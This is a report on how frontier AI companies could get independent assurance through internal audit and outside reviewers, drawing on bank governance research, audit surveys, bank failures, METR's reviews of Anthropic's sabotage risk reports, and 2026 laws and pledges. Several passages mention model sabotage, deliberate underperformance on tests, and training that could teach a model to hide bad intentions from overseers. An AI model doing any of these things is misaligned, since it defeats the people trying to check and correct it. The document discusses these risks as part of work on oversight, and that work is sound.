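| Governance | Who decides, what the board hears, and whether the company keeps its safety commitments | Technical controls that fail despite good procedures | Slowest |

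Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could help someone carry out a major cyberattack. A model audit would examine whether the company's tests were hard enough to reveal the capability. A system audit would check whether staff would notice and could stop a customer misusing the model. A governance audit would look for releases that went ahead while a documented safety concern was unresolved.

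Gomez and colleagues warn companies against stopping at governance audits, which may be tempting because they are the cheapest and least disruptive kind. They cite the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. The company had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it had not patched known weaknesses, and attackers exploited them. An auditor who read only the policies could have given Equifax a good report.

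Their sample plan sets aside 100 days to audit the cyber tests, 100 for the filters that block harmful answers and 80 for incident response. If these are days of one person's work, the three technical audits would take more than a working year.

### How often to audit, and what auditors may see

Banks and other companies typically audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases could occur between annual audits. They still recommend annual audits as the baseline, because more frequent ones would take up too much of safety staff's time. A company would add repeat audits for its fastest-changing risks and automatic monitoring where it can.

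Gomez and colleagues suggest quick reviews for surprises, such as a new way of getting round a model's safeguards. These reviews take six to eight weeks and give a lower level of assurance, and even they could take up half the time between releases. Updating the audit plan takes much less work than doing the audits, since it mostly requires the chief audit executive's time, so Gomez and colleagues want companies to revise it during the year, for instance every quarter.

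The auditor's access is harder to settle. Auditors are supposed to see everything they need, but an AI company's most sensitive asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards, and each additional person with access increases the risk of theft.

Gomez and colleagues therefore sort information into four kinds. Auditors should have full access to structural information, such as board minutes and organisation charts, because it carries little security risk. Procedural information describes how the company designs its tests and controls, so it could help an attacker get round them. Operational information comes from interviews and incident records and shows whether staff follow the procedures. Technical information includes test results, system logs and model weights.

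An auditor who sees only policies and procedures can confirm that a control exists, but not that it works. One example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Without technical information, an auditor cannot give meaningful assurance about the model.

A company can give the auditor access without handing over copies. She could work in a "clean room", a closed computer environment from which she cannot export data, and the company could limit her time there and the number of queries she makes. OpenAI did something similar when it gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, limited access to the hidden reasoning of two of its models. If a company still refuses, the auditor should tell the board which evidence she could not see and that she can therefore offer only limited assurance.

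### The people who know the model best

The hardest part of designing an internal audit function is finding someone who is both competent to judge the work and independent of it. Suppose 12 people at a company understand its tests for biological-weapons risk well enough to judge their quality. Ten of them helped design or run the tests, and an eleventh works on the next model and will receive a bonus when it launches. Only one suitable auditor remains, and that person may not want the job.

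The company could move one of the ten into internal audit and have her wait out the IIA's 12-month cooling-off period before she reviews her old work. At the pace Gomez and colleagues describe, the company might release three more models in that time. If it has also replaced her tests, she can judge the new ones fairly, although her technical knowledge may be out of date. But the wait does little if the company still uses her design, so a sensible rule for AI companies might also depend on whether the current tests derive from the auditor's work.

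Outside specialists avoid some of these problems and bring experience from other companies, but they have their own conflicts of interest. A firm that also sells advice to the company may not want to lose the business, and an evaluator may hope to work there one day. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit roles in either direction, and want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. Outsiders also know less about how the company works, and sharing its secrets with them takes those secrets outside its security systems.

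Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the function. A company can use its own employees, hire an outside firm to do everything, or "co-source" the work, with an internal audit team bringing in specialists for particular audits. The table shows how Gomez and colleagues rate the risk each option poses.

| Staffing | Too little independence | Too little expertise | Leaks of sensitive data | Cost and inflexibility |
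|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgments, and some are debatable. For example, they rate outsourcing as a low risk to independence but warn that commercial conflicts can undermine that independence. The table still shows why they prefer an internal chief audit executive who directs outside experts. The executive knows the company, works inside its security systems and can follow up on problems for years. The experts supply the technical knowledge the executive lacks and make the findings more credible to outsiders.

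In the biological-weapons example, she would decide what the audit should cover and hire two specialists who had no part in the tests. She might let them see the test questions and results in a clean room, without giving them access to the weights. They would judge whether the tests were hard enough. She would check that the company had given them complete results and had released the version of the model it had tested. She would then report to the board and later check whether the research team had fixed the problems.

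The paper cites METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk as an example of limited access. Sabotage risk is the danger that a model might work against its own developer. METR relied mostly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence. This protected Anthropic's secrets but left METR, like a part-time director, dependent on what the company told it. A chief audit executive with full access could check such answers against the evidence before passing them on.

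She could do this only if she understood the evidence, so she would need at least a few technical staff of her own. She would also need enough protection to pass on bad news. For in-house auditors, Gomez and colleagues mention a direct line to the board, separation from the product and safety teams, and pay that does not depend on developing or releasing models. Their list does not include protection from dismissal, but a chief executive who can dismiss the person in charge of the outside experts has considerable influence over what the experts get to see.

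Companies can change the mix of in-house and outsourced auditors over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work between its own staff and outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. An AI company could do the same as it trains its own auditors. However, outsourcing all the work at first would expose the company's secrets when it had the least experience of protecting them from auditors. Gomez and colleagues say that the best arrangement for AI companies needs more research.

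### A challenge from 2026

Brundage and colleagues put much more weight on outsiders. They think the public is right to distrust companies that check "their own homework", and they want genuinely independent third parties to examine AI companies' safety practices, including how those companies make decisions. Schuett uses the same comparison to argue for regulation, and Gomez and colleagues concede that outsiders may see internal audit as a company checking its own homework.

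Part of the disagreement is about who needs the assurance. An internal auditor writes confidential reports for directors, so even a very independent one can do little to reassure an insurer or a customer. Brundage and colleagues want insurers and customers to be able to trust AI companies too. They would also send the full audit reports to boards and have auditors return after major releases or serious incidents, which would partly answer Schuett's objection that outside audits are snapshots.

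If all this worked, a board might get most of what it needs without an internal audit function. But Brundage and colleagues say the two highest of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible. Only at the top level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Until that level is feasible, outsiders will have to take some of what the company tells them on trust, and an internal auditor with full access and a secure job would be well placed to check it.

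## The cases for flexible arrangements and for outside assurance

Some people would let each AI company decide how to organise its assurance, because they think a fixed standard would fit badly. Others think the bank model does not go far enough, because no employee can be independent enough, and that assurance has to come from outside the company.

### Why a fixed standard might fit badly

AI companies have very different governance structures. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety Council. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) names both as governing bodies that could receive an outside reviewer's report. If a rule made auditors report to "the board", Google DeepMind's auditor would presumably report to Alphabet's directors, who also oversee its search and advertising businesses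 and may understand a dangerous model less well than the AGI Safety Council does.

Two recitals in the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, support flexibility. Under the third, the scrutiny and paperwork a company devotes to a systemic risk should be proportionate to that risk. Under the sixth, if a company can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means, its methods are advances that others should consider adopting. For example, a company might find that asking two universities to repeat all its safety tests catches more mistakes than hiring auditors, for less money. A rule requiring a head of audit would then make the company pay for a post it might not need.

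The speed of AI development is another reason to be cautious about detailed rules. Gomez and colleagues support internal audit but leave companies to decide "whether, and how" to set up the function. They note that the computing power used to train models grows four- to fivefold each year, and that standards and evaluation methods are still immature. A detailed rule written today could require auditors to check tests that are no longer used in two years.

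Some stakeholders made a similar argument when they called the Code's second draft too prescriptive. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a US trade association, has argued that no credible independent audit ecosystem for AI exists yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Megan Stokes, the CCIA's state director, also warned in CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* that the costs of conflicting state laws would hurt startups. Neither American argument concerns who may dismiss an assurance lead.

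Requiring fixed roles can also lead to box-ticking. A company that has to appoint a chief audit executive could hire one, give her no technical staff and report that it has complied. Banking associations have made a related complaint about having to document everyone's duties in new formats. But Homewood and colleagues see the same danger in vague rules, because checking compliance becomes a formality when a commitment is loose enough to cover almost any behaviour. A commitment to "appropriate" assurance from a "relevant party" could easily be that loose.

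A flexible standard also lets the company under review choose its reviewer. An executive who dislikes a critical assurance lead can replace her with a friendlier committee and claim that the committee is equivalent. The sixth recital requires a company to demonstrate that its alternative works equally well, but the directors still need someone they trust to check the demonstration. If that person works for the executives who designed the alternative, the check is not independent either.

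The arguments for flexibility are most convincing on what auditors examine, how often they do so and where the company recruits them. They are much weaker on job protection. A rule that directors must approve an assurance lead's dismissal places little burden on the company, works with almost any structure and does not go out of date when the company releases a new model. A standard could therefore require a few protections and leave the other arrangements flexible.

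### Third-party compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues propose that outside reviewers check whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. A reviewer might check, for example, whether a company ran every test it had promised before a release. The proposal leaves it to other reviews to judge whether the framework itself is good enough, so a compliance review would not provide all the assurance that Commitment 8 requires.

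Homewood and colleagues expect three main benefits from outside assurance. Companies would probably follow their frameworks more closely, since research in other fields has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Directors would receive a detailed report from someone outside the company, and employees might tell that person things they had not told senior managers. Governments, customers and competitors would have more reason to believe the company's claims. Competitors' trust matters because some AI companies define acceptable risk partly by what others have already released.

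No type of firm has all the skills a reviewer needs. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on experience with compliance reviews but low on AI expertise. They rate specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research high on AI expertise but low on experience with compliance reviews. They therefore suggest that firms could work together, and they describe three levels of ambition.

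| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Policies and organisation charts | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also operational records and technical evidence |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
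| If the company has not complied | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would provide very little assurance. An accounting firm that knows little about AI would read the company's policies, and the public would learn only that the firm had read them. Yet the company could truthfully advertise that it had undergone an independent review. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning reviews of this kind.

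### What METR could and could not inspect

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage. It gave METR a draft on August 20, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed on October 28. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought some of the reasoning was overconfident.

METR saw more than the public did, because Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its own teams, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier internal ruling on how autonomous the model was. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests.

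To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for each new model, and it could not publish the company's answers to the checklist.

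A question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of that text, where people might otherwise notice them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A good internal auditor could have asked the same question, but Anthropic did not correct its account until an outsider asked.

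Anthropic could review METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic made no changes, and METR understood that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve its conclusions. But this understanding was informal, so it offers little protection to a future reviewer whose conclusions the company dislikes.

METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. The review came too late to influence the release, because the model had already been in public use for weeks. METR said it would have been less confident without that period of use, which had passed without a major incident.

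### Laws and pledges in 2026

METR's reviews happened because Anthropic agreed to them. In 2026, Illinois required outside audits, while the federal government and the companies relied on voluntary commitments.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois: yearly independent audit | Binding | Law since July; audits start in 2028 |
| White House accord: outside auditor or evaluator and a board committee | None | Signed in September |
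| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | None | METR's access began in October |
| OpenAI: embedded evaluators | None | Agreements with four assessors since November |
| FRONTIER Act: federal AI bill | None unless Congress passes it | Under revision |

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). The law applies to companies that train models above a certain level of computing power and that, together with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, the company must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The comparable laws in California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

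The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

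The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry them out. An auditor could therefore ask whether the chief executive can dismiss the person who checks the model tests. But the law does not require the company to have such a person or to send the audit report to its directors. The penalty for skipping an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, and at most $3 million for a later one.

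Congress could still override the Illinois audits. One clause of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including third-party auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). On November 19, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules. Her version would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes.

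The White House accord of September 29 is closer to the three lines model than the Illinois law is. CBS News reports that it calls for internal oversight teams, independent outside audits and a board committee to oversee the reports from both. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia joined it. But the accord is voluntary, so no authority can fine a company for failing to follow it.

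On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, comparing them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team this access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic's staff may share almost everything with them except user data, legal information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can ask for redactions in predefined categories.

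OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge as Amodei. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz considers this plausible because the accord requires less than Altman's pledge.

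### Payment, access and secrets

Many outside reviewers depend on the company they review for income, even though they are not its employees. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors want to keep large clients and may therefore be too positive. A small evaluation firm is under more pressure than a large accounting firm, because one AI company could provide much of its income. Concern for reputation works against this pressure, since a reviewer that nobody trusts would struggle to sell its reviews.

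More than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisational leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of September 18, 2026. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings and do no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic, does not seem to meet the last condition. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would avoid this problem if they had enough.

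An outside assessor depends on the company for more than payment, because the company usually chooses the assessor too. Under the Illinois law, the company hires its auditor each year, and the section on audits does not require directors to approve a change. If an audit firm criticized the company, an executive could therefore replace it by not renewing its contract. The head of internal audit at an EU bank has more protection in this respect, because an executive cannot remove them without the supervisory directors' consent.

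Voluntary access creates a similar weakness. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with banks. A bank supervisor has legal powers and can stay after an unwelcome finding, whereas an embedded evaluator stays only as long as the company allows it. This is a strong objection to treating the evaluators as regulators but a weaker one to using them to inform directors and the public, because even a reviewer who could lose access can find mistakes, as METR did in 2025.

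Wider access also makes leaks more likely. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and dividing sensitive tasks among them. The Illinois law lets companies make auditors work on the premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These are sensible precautions for model weights, but an auditor who is barred from taking notes will struggle to show later how she reached a finding. A company that wanted to obstruct an audit could impose the same restrictions on ordinary documents.

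Even an outside assessor with good access needs employees who are willing to talk. Homewood and colleagues expect some to stay silent because they fear retaliation, want to protect the value of their pay or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make their colleagues more careful about what they tell an assessor.

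### Two factual questions

The supporters of internal audit, flexible standards and outside assurance disagree partly because they make different assumptions about two matters of fact.

One question is whether formal independence changes behaviour. If auditors with protected jobs report more bad news, and directors act on it, a flexible standard without that protection lacks something valuable. If executives find ways round the protection, or auditors stay silent anyway, companies may lose little by choosing their own arrangements. The same question applies to outside assurance, because a reviewer whose contract guarantees independence might not be any more critical in practice.

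The other is whether staff in AI companies can use formal independence if they get it. An assurance lead might have a direct line to the board and still lack the expertise to dispute a test result, or own so many shares that she does not want to. If these problems are common, the case for outsiders is stronger. But outsiders also rely on what employees tell them, so they would not fully solve the problem in a company where employees are afraid to speak.

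## Whether formal independence changed behaviour in finance

Formal independence is easier to study in finance than in AI, because there are hundreds of banks and the crisis of 2007–2008 hit them all at about the same time. Before the crisis, some US banks had a chief risk officer (CRO) who was among the best-paid executives or reported directly to the board, while others had no CRO at all. Researchers could later check which of these banks had done worse.

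### Risk functions and losses in the crisis

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) scored 74 of the largest listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score used published facts, such as whether the chief risk officer was one of the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had shares that were less prone to very large falls in 2007 and 2008.

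The 2013 published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* covers 1995 to 2010. It found that banks with high scores also had fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis. Over the whole period, a high score in one year went with lower tail risk (the risk of rare but very large losses) and higher profits relative to assets in the next. Because the score came first, the pattern is less likely to have arisen from a bad year weakening the risk function.

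The index measures a CRO's standing more than the CRO's protection. It does not record who could dismiss the CRO, so the study cannot show whether a rule on dismissal works. It also counts high pay as a sign of strength, whereas EU law mainly regulates what the pay depends on. The two are compatible, since a CRO can earn a lot without earning more when lending grows.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined the reporting line itself in a sample of up to 372 US banks. It measured performance by the return from holding a bank's shares through the crisis and by the bank's return on equity, which is profit relative to shareholders' money. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board did better on both measures than banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else.

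Aebi and colleagues also checked more familiar signs of good governance, such as the independence of the board. Most had no significant relationship with performance in the crisis, and some had a negative one, so the result on CROs does not seem to reflect good governance in general. However, the study covers one crisis in one country, and share returns measure only the losses of a bank's owners, not the damage the bank did to others.

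### Strong functions or cautious banks

Neither study could assign CROs to banks at random. Suppose a bank's main shareholder dislikes risk, so he insists on a powerful CRO and also tells the chief executive to stay out of the riskiest mortgages. The bank then survives the crisis in good shape, but it would have done so without the powerful CRO.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as a long tradition of caution. They also used a method that allows for a company's past risk to affect the later strength of its risk function. The result held with both methods. But neither fully accounts for a change that affects the risk function and the company's risk at the same time, such as a new chief executive who promotes the CRO and sells the risky mortgages in the same year.

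Laws that force banks to change could be a better test, since reluctant banks must comply too. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required US bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) found that setting one up did not reduce a bank's risk on average. Many large and complex banks already had one before the law required it.

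This does not directly contradict the studies on CROs, because a committee of part-time directors differs from a senior manager who monitors risk all day. Stulz and colleagues also theorise that a committee can be valuable even if nobody expects it to lower risk. A bank makes money by taking risks, so a well-informed board might approve a loan that a less informed one would have refused. Their interviews about the committees' work only partly supported this theory.

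*Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies after regulators had raised their standards, found a more favourable result. Companies whose boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept performed significantly better, and the practices were also associated with differences in tail risk. Cause and effect are again unclear, because well-run companies may have adopted the practices sooner or more fully. The practices also concern what boards decide rather than how independent their staff are.

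Together, these studies make it plausible that a senior CRO with direct access to the board helps a bank avoid large losses. They provide much weaker evidence that a reluctant bank would get the same benefit if the law required it to create the post. None of the studies focused on internal auditors, so they provide little evidence about that role.

### Requests to change an audit finding

The evidence on auditors comes mainly from surveys. Larry Rittenberg of the University of Wisconsin and Patricia Miller of Deloitte surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America, according to the Wisconsin School of Business's *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*. Nearly 55% said someone had asked them at least once to leave out or modify a finding. The survey was not limited to banks.

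FM magazine's *"Pervasive" pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* reports that 32% had been asked to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against another person. Rittenberg partly blamed ineffective audit committees, the board committees to which auditors usually report. In other cases, company lawyers who wanted to protect an executive had opposed the audit head.

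A larger survey, the IIA's in 2015, gave a lower figure. It received 14,518 responses from internal auditors in 166 countries, about a quarter of them audit heads. Nearly one in four auditors reported pressure to change or suppress a finding, according to Accounting Today's *Internal auditors confront ethical pressures*. Among audit heads, 29% had experienced it occasionally or frequently, compared with 20% of ordinary staff.

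The survey does not establish that pressure grows with seniority, because 14% of staff declined to answer the question, compared with 5% of audit heads. The survey's author thought that some of those who declined may have felt intimidated. If everyone who declined had been under pressure, the share under pressure would be 34% in both groups.

Both surveys probably miss some of the worst cases. An audit head who lost her job after refusing to change a report would no longer be an audit head when the questionnaire arrived, and one who gave in might not want to admit it. But people who have faced such pressure may also be more likely to respond. A request to change a finding can also be legitimate if the auditor has made a mistake.

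The surveys show that executives and others try to influence auditors, which is the problem independence rules are meant to address. The figures do not show how often auditors gave in, or whether those with protected jobs refused more often. A rule that only directors can dismiss an auditor is meant to make such requests easier to refuse, and may not reduce their number.

### An experiment on reporting lines

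*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) tested one part of independence directly. It asked 172 experienced internal auditors to judge the risk of fraud in a case, and varied whether they would report to management or to the audit committee. If a direct line to the board makes auditors more candid, those who reported to the committee should have been at least as willing to call the risk high as those who reported to management.

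Auditors felt more personally threatened by reporting a high risk to the audit committee than to management, and they gave lower risk assessments when reporting to the committee. Norman and colleagues note that this contradicts the expected benefits of requiring auditors to report to the committee, and that the committee itself can threaten an auditor's independence.

A likely explanation is that a warning to directors has greater consequences. If an auditor tells the finance chief that fraud is likely, the finance chief can look into it quietly. If the auditor tells the directors, they may demand an investigation, and the executives will know who raised the concern. The auditor sees the directors a few times a year but works with the executives every day.

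Unlike in the bank studies, the researchers decided who reported to whom, so the difference cannot be explained by cautious companies choosing a particular reporting line. However, the case was invented and nobody's job depended on the answer. It also dealt with fraud, and auditors may behave differently when judging whether a technical test was hard enough. Still, the result seriously challenges the view that a direct line to the board is sufficient. If auditors hold back because they fear the consequences, they need protection from those consequences as well as a direct reporting line.

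### Failures at four banks

Inquiries into bank failures show that independent oversight can fail in three ways. Some banks had no formal independence, or the post meant to provide it was vacant. In others, executives overrode the independent staff. In others, the staff were independent but did not notice the problem or did not press it. These inquiries are a biased sample because they leave out banks where the CRO stopped a bad deal in time.

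Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, the bank had no CRO for much of 2022, while interest rates were rising quickly. That year, managers also changed a model assumption so that the measured risk fell, though the bank still held the bonds. A CRO might have objected. But the bank had broken its own limits on interest rate risk at times since 2017, when it did have a CRO, so the vacancy cannot be the whole explanation.

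HBOS, a British bank rescued in 2008, is the best-known example of an alleged override. The chief executive removed Paul Moore, the head of group regulatory risk, in 2004, and Moore's successor came from sales. Moore later told Parliament that he had warned the bank about its sales culture and how fast it was growing. HBOS disputed that it removed him because of these warnings, and a review it commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG supported the bank.

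The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) found that the central risk function at HBOS had low status compared with the lending divisions. It also found that successive heads of risk lacked experience in the field and knew that their next promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. A head of risk who hopes to run a lending division next has a good reason not to annoy its managers, even if no executive makes a threat.

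At Credit Suisse, staff had the information and the authority but did not use them properly. The bank lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos, an investment firm that had made huge bets on a few shares, could not pay what it owed. A report the board commissioned from the law firm Paul, Weiss found no fraud. The bank's systems had shown that Archegos was far over its limits, and some employees had raised concerns, but both the business and the risk function failed to act. The report also criticised a culture of avoiding difficult conversations.

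At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Claudia Russ Anderson was the risk officer for their division. According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025), which supervises national banks in the US, she failed to "credibly challenge" the division's pay scheme between 2013 and 2016. Doing so would have meant challenging her boss, because she reported to the head of the division and had only a secondary line to the bank's chief risk officer, as an investigation by the bank's own directors had found in 2017.

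David Julian, the chief auditor, had a much stronger formal position because he reported to a board committee. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) held him and Paul McLinko, an audit director, responsible for failures in auditing the misconduct. According to the OCC, they did not plan audits that would have detected how widespread the misconduct was, and they did not escalate the problem.

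The OCC later gave up most of the money it had sought. American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off* reports that the OCC first wanted $2 million from Julian, raised its demand to $7 million when he refused to settle, and imposed the higher sum in January 2025. In April, after he had moved to appeal, he settled for $100,000 and McLinko settled for $50,000, according to the OCC. Both also accepted personal cease-and-desist orders. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that the OCC later settled with Russ Anderson for no money, after originally imposing a $10 million penalty.

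The settlements leave it uncertain how much Julian and Russ Anderson were to blame. No appeals court ruled on the decisions against them, and the rulings of the administrative judge who first heard the Russ Anderson case had drawn harsh criticism. The episode also does little to deter auditors from staying silent. A chief executive can dismiss an auditor quickly, whereas the OCC spent more than five years pursuing Julian and settled for less than 2% of the penalty it had imposed.

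Today's EU bank rules would have helped in some of these cases but not in all of them.

| Case | Main failure | What the EU rules would probably have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | No CRO for much of 2022 | They require a head of risk management, but a supervisor would have had to insist that the bank fill the post quickly |
| HBOS | Low status of the risk function; disputed removal of a senior risk officer | Directors would have had to approve the removal in advance if Moore counted as the head of a control function; they might have agreed |
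| Wells Fargo, divisional risk officer | Worked for the head of the division she monitored | They require control functions to be separate from the business, so the bank could hardly have defended the arrangement |
| Wells Fargo, chief auditor | Alleged failure to detect and escalate | Little, because he already reported to directors |
| Credit Suisse | Warnings that staff did not act on | Little, because the bank already had a separate risk function |

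Structural rules are most useful where the structure was the problem. They could have given Russ Anderson a different boss, but would not have made Credit Suisse's risk staff insist that Archegos reduce its positions. In cases like Credit Suisse's, expertise, enough staff and directors who welcome bad news may matter more, but they are harder to write into law.

### What supervisors find

The 2018 *Peer review of key functions* by EIOPA, the European insurance regulator, examined how supervisors apply the rules on these functions. It found that the head of internal audit also held another key function at some insurers in 15 countries, although this was fairly rare. In some cases, the head of audit also did operational work, which could lead to conflicts of interest. Small insurers used combined roles most often, but some large ones did too, and EIOPA wanted supervisors to challenge them more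 strongly.

These findings concern formal independence. The law already restricted combining internal audit with other roles, but some insurers did so anyway, in some cases with work that the exception does not cover. So a binding rule can also fail because nobody checks whether a company qualifies for the exception.

EIOPA concluded in its *Follow-up report to peer review* (2021) that supervision of key functions had improved after the review, although a few countries were still developing their practices. *EIOPA report on peer review of key functions* (Radmore, 2021) reports that twelve national supervisors had carried out all the actions EIOPA recommended to them and six had done so only in part. But EIOPA measured what supervisors did and did not test whether insurers with a separate auditor had fewer problems than insurers without one.

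Every year, the European Central Bank (ECB) scores each bank it supervises directly. In the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), which covers 105 banks, scores for internal governance and risk management had improved but were still below average. The ECB found lasting weaknesses in how well management bodies worked, in risk culture, and in banks' ability to collect and report data on their own risks. The first weakness matters for independence because a chief risk officer whose independence is well protected still achieves little if directors do not understand warnings or do not act on them.

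The problem persisted a year later. In 2026, the ECB required 78 banks to correct new shortcomings, and 24% of the corrective measures concerned internal governance (Becker, 2026, *EZB*, Reuters report), up from 17% in 2025 (ECB, 2025, press release).

That does not mean governance became worse, because the total number of new measures fell by about half (Bentzien, 2026, in *EZB*). For every 100 new measures in 2025, there were about 50 in 2026, and the number that concerned governance fell from 17 to 12. This decline may reflect the ECB's decision to concentrate on the most serious weaknesses more than any change at banks.

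Rules on independent control functions have applied to large euro area banks for more than a decade, so the ECB's findings show that such rules do not guarantee good governance. The rules may still have helped, since nobody knows how the same banks would have scored without them.

### How much of this applies to AI companies

The finding that auditors come under pressure is the most likely to apply to AI companies. The surveys covered many countries and included auditors outside finance, and the pressure came from people with a stake in the result. An AI company that has promised customers a new model has at least as much reason to want a mild report as a bank with a sales target.

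The evidence on chief risk officers is less useful for understanding the gap in the Code, because that gap concerns whoever gives the board assurance, not the executive who monitors risk. The evidence on auditors includes surveys that don't compare protected and unprotected staff, and an experiment in which a direct reporting line to the board made people more careful about what they reported.

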